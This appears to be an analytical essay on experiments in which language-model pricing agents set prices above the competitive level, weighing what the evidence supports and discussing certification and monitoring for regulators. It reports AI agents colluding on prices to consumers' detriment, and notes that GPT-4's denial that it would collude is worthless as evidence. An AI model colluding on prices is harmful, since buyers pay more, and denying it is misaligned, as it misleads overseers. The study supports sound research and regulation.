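Researchers, lawyers and regulators want to know how language models price in general, but experiments show only what particular models did in particular markets. Developers will withdraw most of those models within a few years. Whether a result still matters then depends on how much the paper claimed.

### Four claims of increasing strength

An experiment that supports a weak claim well can still provide little support for a stronger one. The table lists four claims from weakest to strongest. "High prices" here means prices above the Bertrand–Nash price.

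| Claim | Evidence it needs | If the model drifts | If the model is retired | If there are few runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: some model has set high prices in some set-up | One well-documented experiment | The exact version becomes uncertain | The claim stays true, but nobody can make new runs | Little harm if prices were clearly high |
| Snapshot: a named snapshot usually sets high prices in a stated set-up | Many independent runs | The runs may describe a mixture of models | It becomes a claim about the past | The claim may fail |
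| Type: models from one provider, or of one kind, usually set high prices | Several models of that type, and others for comparison | It is less clear which models the sample contains | The sample may no longer resemble current models | Less harm than having few models |
| General: language models usually set high prices | A representative sample of models, in several set-ups | As for a type | As for a type | As for a type |

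The GPT-4 experiment is enough to support the existence claim. O3-mini's prices later fell to the competitive level, but this did not refute the claim, which was not about o3-mini. Only a fault in the original experiment, such as a benchmark price calculated for the wrong number of firms, could refute it. Anyone with the saved prices could find this mistake, even after the model was retired.

The existence claim is also easy to satisfy, since a program that picked prices at random between 1 and 4.50 would charge more than 1.473 about six times in seven. The GPT-4 result is more interesting because GPT-4 had shown it could find a profitable price, and because the firms in its markets earned more than the competitive profit. Prices were also high in Lee's gpt-5-nano markets, but in most of them the firms earned less than they would have under competition.

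For the snapshot claim, "usually" must mean at least that more than half of all runs end with high prices. Six such runs out of six, or eight out of nine, are enough to show this at the standard 95 percent confidence level. The result holds only for the prompt, memory design and run length tested.

A claim about a provider's models requires testing more than one of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 came close to the monopoly profit, GPT-5.2 settled about halfway, GPT-5-mini charged far more than a monopolist would, and o3-mini's prices fell to the competitive level. The experiments differed in other ways too, but knowing only that OpenAI made these models would not have been enough to predict the results.

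### How the wording of the original claim widened

Fish and colleagues named GPT-4 as the model behind their agents in their March 2024 abstract. By November 2024, they had removed the name and written that agents based on language models "autonomously collude in oligopoly settings to the detriment of consumers". Their main duopoly experiment still used only GPT-4. They did not collect data from a repeat of it with another model, GPT-5.2, until February 2026, more than a year after they broadened the wording.

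The later wording is ambiguous. A reader can take "agents based on language models collude" as a claim about every such agent, like "triangles have three sides", or as a claim that could hold even if most of them don't, like "ticks carry Lyme disease", which is true although most ticks don't carry it. Fish and colleagues are more careful in their discussion. They write that such agents "can quickly and robustly arrive at supracompetitive price levels", where "can" limits the claim to the existence of agents that do this.

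"Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" gives several grounds for generalizing beyond GPT-4. One is that a firm would not use a model that prices badly. At the time, GPT-4 was the only one of five models to pass the monopoly screening test, so it was the only usable pricing agent among them. This argument has weakened as more models have become good at pricing, because a single model no longer represents the class.

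High prices also persisted when the market or the agents changed. In one test, Fish and colleagues gave one firm instructions P1 and the other P2. Over 21 runs, both firms consistently set supracompetitive prices, and the P2 firm charged less and earned more. The result therefore does not require both firms to use the same instructions.

Their auction experiment gives more limited support. Two bidders repeatedly competed for an item that was worth the same to both, so under competition each should bid the full value and make no profit. Bidders told in their prompt that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5 percent of the item's value on average, while those told that higher bids win more often earned only 0.6 percent. Because the same model colluded or competed depending on one sentence in the prompt, the experiment supports the claim that language models can collude in different kinds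 of market, but not that they usually do.

For other providers' models, Fish and colleagues point to *EconEvals*, where they found a tendency towards high prices "to varying degrees" in several models, including some from the Claude and Gemini series. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models could communicate and used this to collude.

The evidence does not show how common high prices are or why they occur. Fish and colleagues link GPT-4's prices to concern about price wars in its output, but they do not know what in its training produced that concern. If they knew, they could check whether other models had the same training and predict how those models would behave. They also acknowledge that their market is simple.

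### Four models or eighty runs

Lee doubted from the start that the tendency found in GPT-4 was a property of language models in general, and he tested whether models differ. The mean profit indices in his four single-model markets were 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT, an average of 0.40.

The precision of this average depends on what it describes. If it describes only how these four models behave in this market, the uncertainty comes from variation between runs. With 20 runs per model, the 95 percent interval is about 0.30 to 0.50.

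If the four models are supposed to represent language models in general, each model counts as one observation. The interval is then

average ± t × s ÷ √k

where k is the number of models, s is the standard deviation of their mean indices, and t is a multiplier that grows as k shrinks. Here s is 0.44 and t is 3.18, so the interval is 0.70 either way. It runs from −0.30 to 1.10, which includes the competitive outcome and extends past the full monopoly profit. Eighty runs can therefore say a good deal about four models and almost nothing about the average language model.

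Even unlimited runs of the same models would narrow the interval only from ±0.70 to about ±0.68, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from differences between models. The next table shows what a researcher could achieve by spreading the same 80 runs over more models, assuming that models and runs vary as much as in Lee's data.

| Models | Runs per model | 95% interval for the average model |
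|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | ± 0.70 |
| 8 | 10 | ± 0.38 |
| 20 | 4 | ± 0.23 |
| 40 | 2 | ± 0.17 |

The best design for a general claim about a class of models is the worst for a snapshot claim about the models tested, because two runs per model provide little information about any one of them. Researchers therefore have to choose which claim a study is meant to support.

Counting models instead of averaging them leads to a similar conclusion. All four of Lee's models had an average price above the Bertrand–Nash price, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all models that would do so starts at 40 percent. His result is therefore consistent with fewer than half of all models pricing this way.

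These calculations also require a random sample of models, but the tested models were not chosen at random. Lee chose only cheap models, and he notes that larger ones may behave differently. It is also unclear what population he could have sampled from. A list of all published models would include thousands that no firm would use for pricing. A regulator would probably want to weight models by how many sellers use them, but none of these studies includes those figures.

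Models are not independent of each other either, because developers train them on overlapping public text and then adjust them with similar methods. GPT-4 and Gemini, for example, were both trained on human ratings of their answers. If a researcher tests 20 models, five from each of four providers, and results within a provider have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 models provide about as much information as seven independent ones. That number is lower if results are also correlated across providers.

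If high prices come from something common to most developers' training data, such as business advice to avoid price wars, an untested model with similar training will probably behave like the tested ones. Fish and colleagues suggest that models might also learn anticompetitive pricing from published antitrust cases and from papers like their own. But shared training data is little help in predicting how a model with very different training will behave, and it can't explain why Lee's four models differed so much.

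Models also change faster than researchers can sample them. Lee expects that his ranking of the four models "will not last". He thinks a broader pattern will last, in which one model sets the price level, another keeps the market from settling, and the firms that follow collect most of the profit. Theories of price leadership predict part of this pattern for firms of any kind. Those theories are a better reason to expect it elsewhere than results from four models.

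### Do more advanced reasoning models collude less?

Based on their runs with GPT-4o and o3-mini, Bagaria and colleagues suggest that more advanced models, "particularly those with improved reasoning capabilities", are less likely to produce supracompetitive prices. They hypothesize that a smarter model reacts faster to its rival and so reaches the competitive price sooner.

They rank the models by a general intelligence index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, on which GPT-4 scored 36, GPT-4o 50 and o3-mini 63 in July 2025. The prices seem to follow this order, since GPT-4 kept prices high, GPT-4o reached the competitive price slowly and o3-mini reached it faster.

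GPT-5.2 does not fit the hypothesis that smarter models reach the competitive price sooner. It is almost a year newer than o3-mini, and its prices were still high when its runs ended at period 300. But the hypothesis doesn't specify how much sooner. To settle the matter, someone would have to run GPT-5.2 for 1,000 periods or more.

Keppo and colleagues tested two reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and one from DeepSeek, which also priced high when both sellers were patient. Of the four reasoning models with duopoly results, only o3-mini ended at the competitive price. These results give little support to the idea that reasoning models collude less, although the other three might also have reached the competitive price in longer runs.

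Even without these results, the original comparison could not have established the claim. It had one model with reasoning and one without, so any other difference between the two, such as GPT-4o's poor screening results, could explain the prices. Elsewhere in the same post, Bagaria and colleagues make a weaker claim that fits the evidence better, writing that an algorithm's sophistication "may not be correlated" with supracompetitive pricing.

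"Reasoning model" is also an awkward category, because many models can answer with or without reasoning. A better test would compare each model with itself. All four models in Lee's experiment have a reasoning control. Claude and DeepSeek have an on/off switch, and Gemini and GPT have several levels, the lowest being "minimal". Another 80 runs with more reasoning would give four such comparisons.

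Four pairs would still be too few for a conclusion about reasoning in general. If reasoning made no difference, all four pairs would show a change in the same direction one time in eight by chance. With six pairs the probability falls to about 3 percent, so a test that counts only the direction of each change needs at least six to give a significant result. The runs would also have to use identical prompts and histories and last long enough to show whether prices fall late.

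### How the claims enter policy

Antitrust commentators sometimes summarize these experiments as showing that agents based on language models consistently learn to charge supracompetitive prices. "Consistently" is too strong, since DeepSeek-V3.1 priced below the competitive level on average under P2. Bagaria and colleagues conclude, more optimistically, that advanced agents can price efficiently at competitive levels, but this also goes further than the samples allow.

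Bagaria and colleagues' policy advice depends less on the disputed claim, because an authority can follow it without knowing how the average language model behaves. They want authorities to assess each case separately, looking at the number of firms, how easily new ones can enter, how often prices change, and whether firms can detect and punish a price cut.

Much of current enforcement doesn't depend on a general claim about language models. Existing law generally requires an agreement between firms. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission argued in a joint 2024 legal brief, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that competitors can act together by jointly handing key decisions to a common algorithm. That argument rests on what the firms did. Existing law is harder to apply to collusion without an agreement, and a general claim about language models would matter most in those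 cases.

Lee also warns about liability, because in his mixed markets the firm whose model raised the price was not the one that profited most. A rule that punished the price leader would punish the firm that gained least among the three more profitable models, while one that punished the biggest winner would punish a follower. A single example is enough to show that the leader and the biggest winner can be different firms, and this existence claim is useful to anyone drafting a rule.

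Another option is to control the agents before firms use them. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that asked in 2023 whether new rules should set conditions for the use of pricing algorithms, with controls to prevent collusion. One such control would be a certificate, which a testing body would grant if the agent kept prices near the competitive level in simulated markets.

Asking the agent would take much less work, but the answer is worthless as evidence. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers. The reply was that it would not, and that such behaviour is illegal and unethical.

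To be 95 percent sure that the agent colludes in fewer than one market in 20, the testing body would need 59 runs without a collusive market, because an agent that colluded in 5 percent of markets would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing 59 runs without colluding. At Garra's cost of at most $1.20 per run, this comes to about $70.

The certificate would then cover one snapshot with one prompt, one memory design and one kind of rival. The kind of rival matters a great deal, since Lee's DeepSeek firms earned far more alongside Gemini firms than against copies of themselves. Markets with both Gemini and Claude were the most collusive, with an index of 0.92. An agent that passed a test against its own copies could still end up in a highly collusive market. Testing two prompts against four kinds of rival would take 472 runs and cost about $570, which is still cheap for a commercial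 product.

An update is a bigger problem than the cost. Once the provider changes the model, the 59 runs apply to a version that the firm no longer uses. The new version may well behave the same way, but the testing body could not assume so, because DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 had different screening results.

A certificate for a model alias could lapse without anyone noticing, so a certificate would have to name a snapshot or, for an open-weight model, the exact weights file. It would expire when the provider retired that version, perhaps within a year and a half. The testing body could use an automatic check for changes in the model's output to decide when to repeat the test. Even if the certified agent stayed the same, a competitor might update its own agent and change the market outcome.

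For this reason, some regulators may prefer to monitor prices after firms start using an agent. Fish and colleagues cite computer scientists who try to detect collusive behaviour from the prices that algorithms set in practice. This method does not depend on the model staying the same, but it can find a problem only after buyers have started paying higher prices.

### A warning without a rate

Someone worried about algorithmic collusion could object that these requirements are too strict. Doctors warn patients about a drug's side effect after a number of well-documented cases, often before anyone knows how common it is. A competition authority could likewise warn firms that independent pricing agents may keep prices high, even if it doesn't know what share of models do so.

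In experiments by five research teams, ten models from four companies each charged more than the Bertrand–Nash price on average in at least one set-up. The markets had two to four sellers and, in some cases, identical products, and one team also found collusion in auctions. A quirk of GPT-4 or a flaw in one program could not explain all of these results. They are enough to reject the assumption that agents will compete unless someone tells them to collude.

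The experiments are only partly independent, because most use the same demand formula and several copy or shorten P1, the text that favours high prices. Studies that find high prices may also be more likely to be published. Similar results from the auctions and the markets with identical products are therefore stronger evidence than another run of the standard duopoly with P1.

A warning can also be specific where the evidence is specific. Hiding a rival's prices lowered prices in two experiments with different models, and the wording of the instructions mattered for both GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. A firm can act on these findings by testing its own agent with its own prompt before deployment. An authority that wants to estimate how much buyers lose, or to treat one type of model more strictly than another, still needs a rate. To estimate that rate, it would first have to find out which models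 sellers use.
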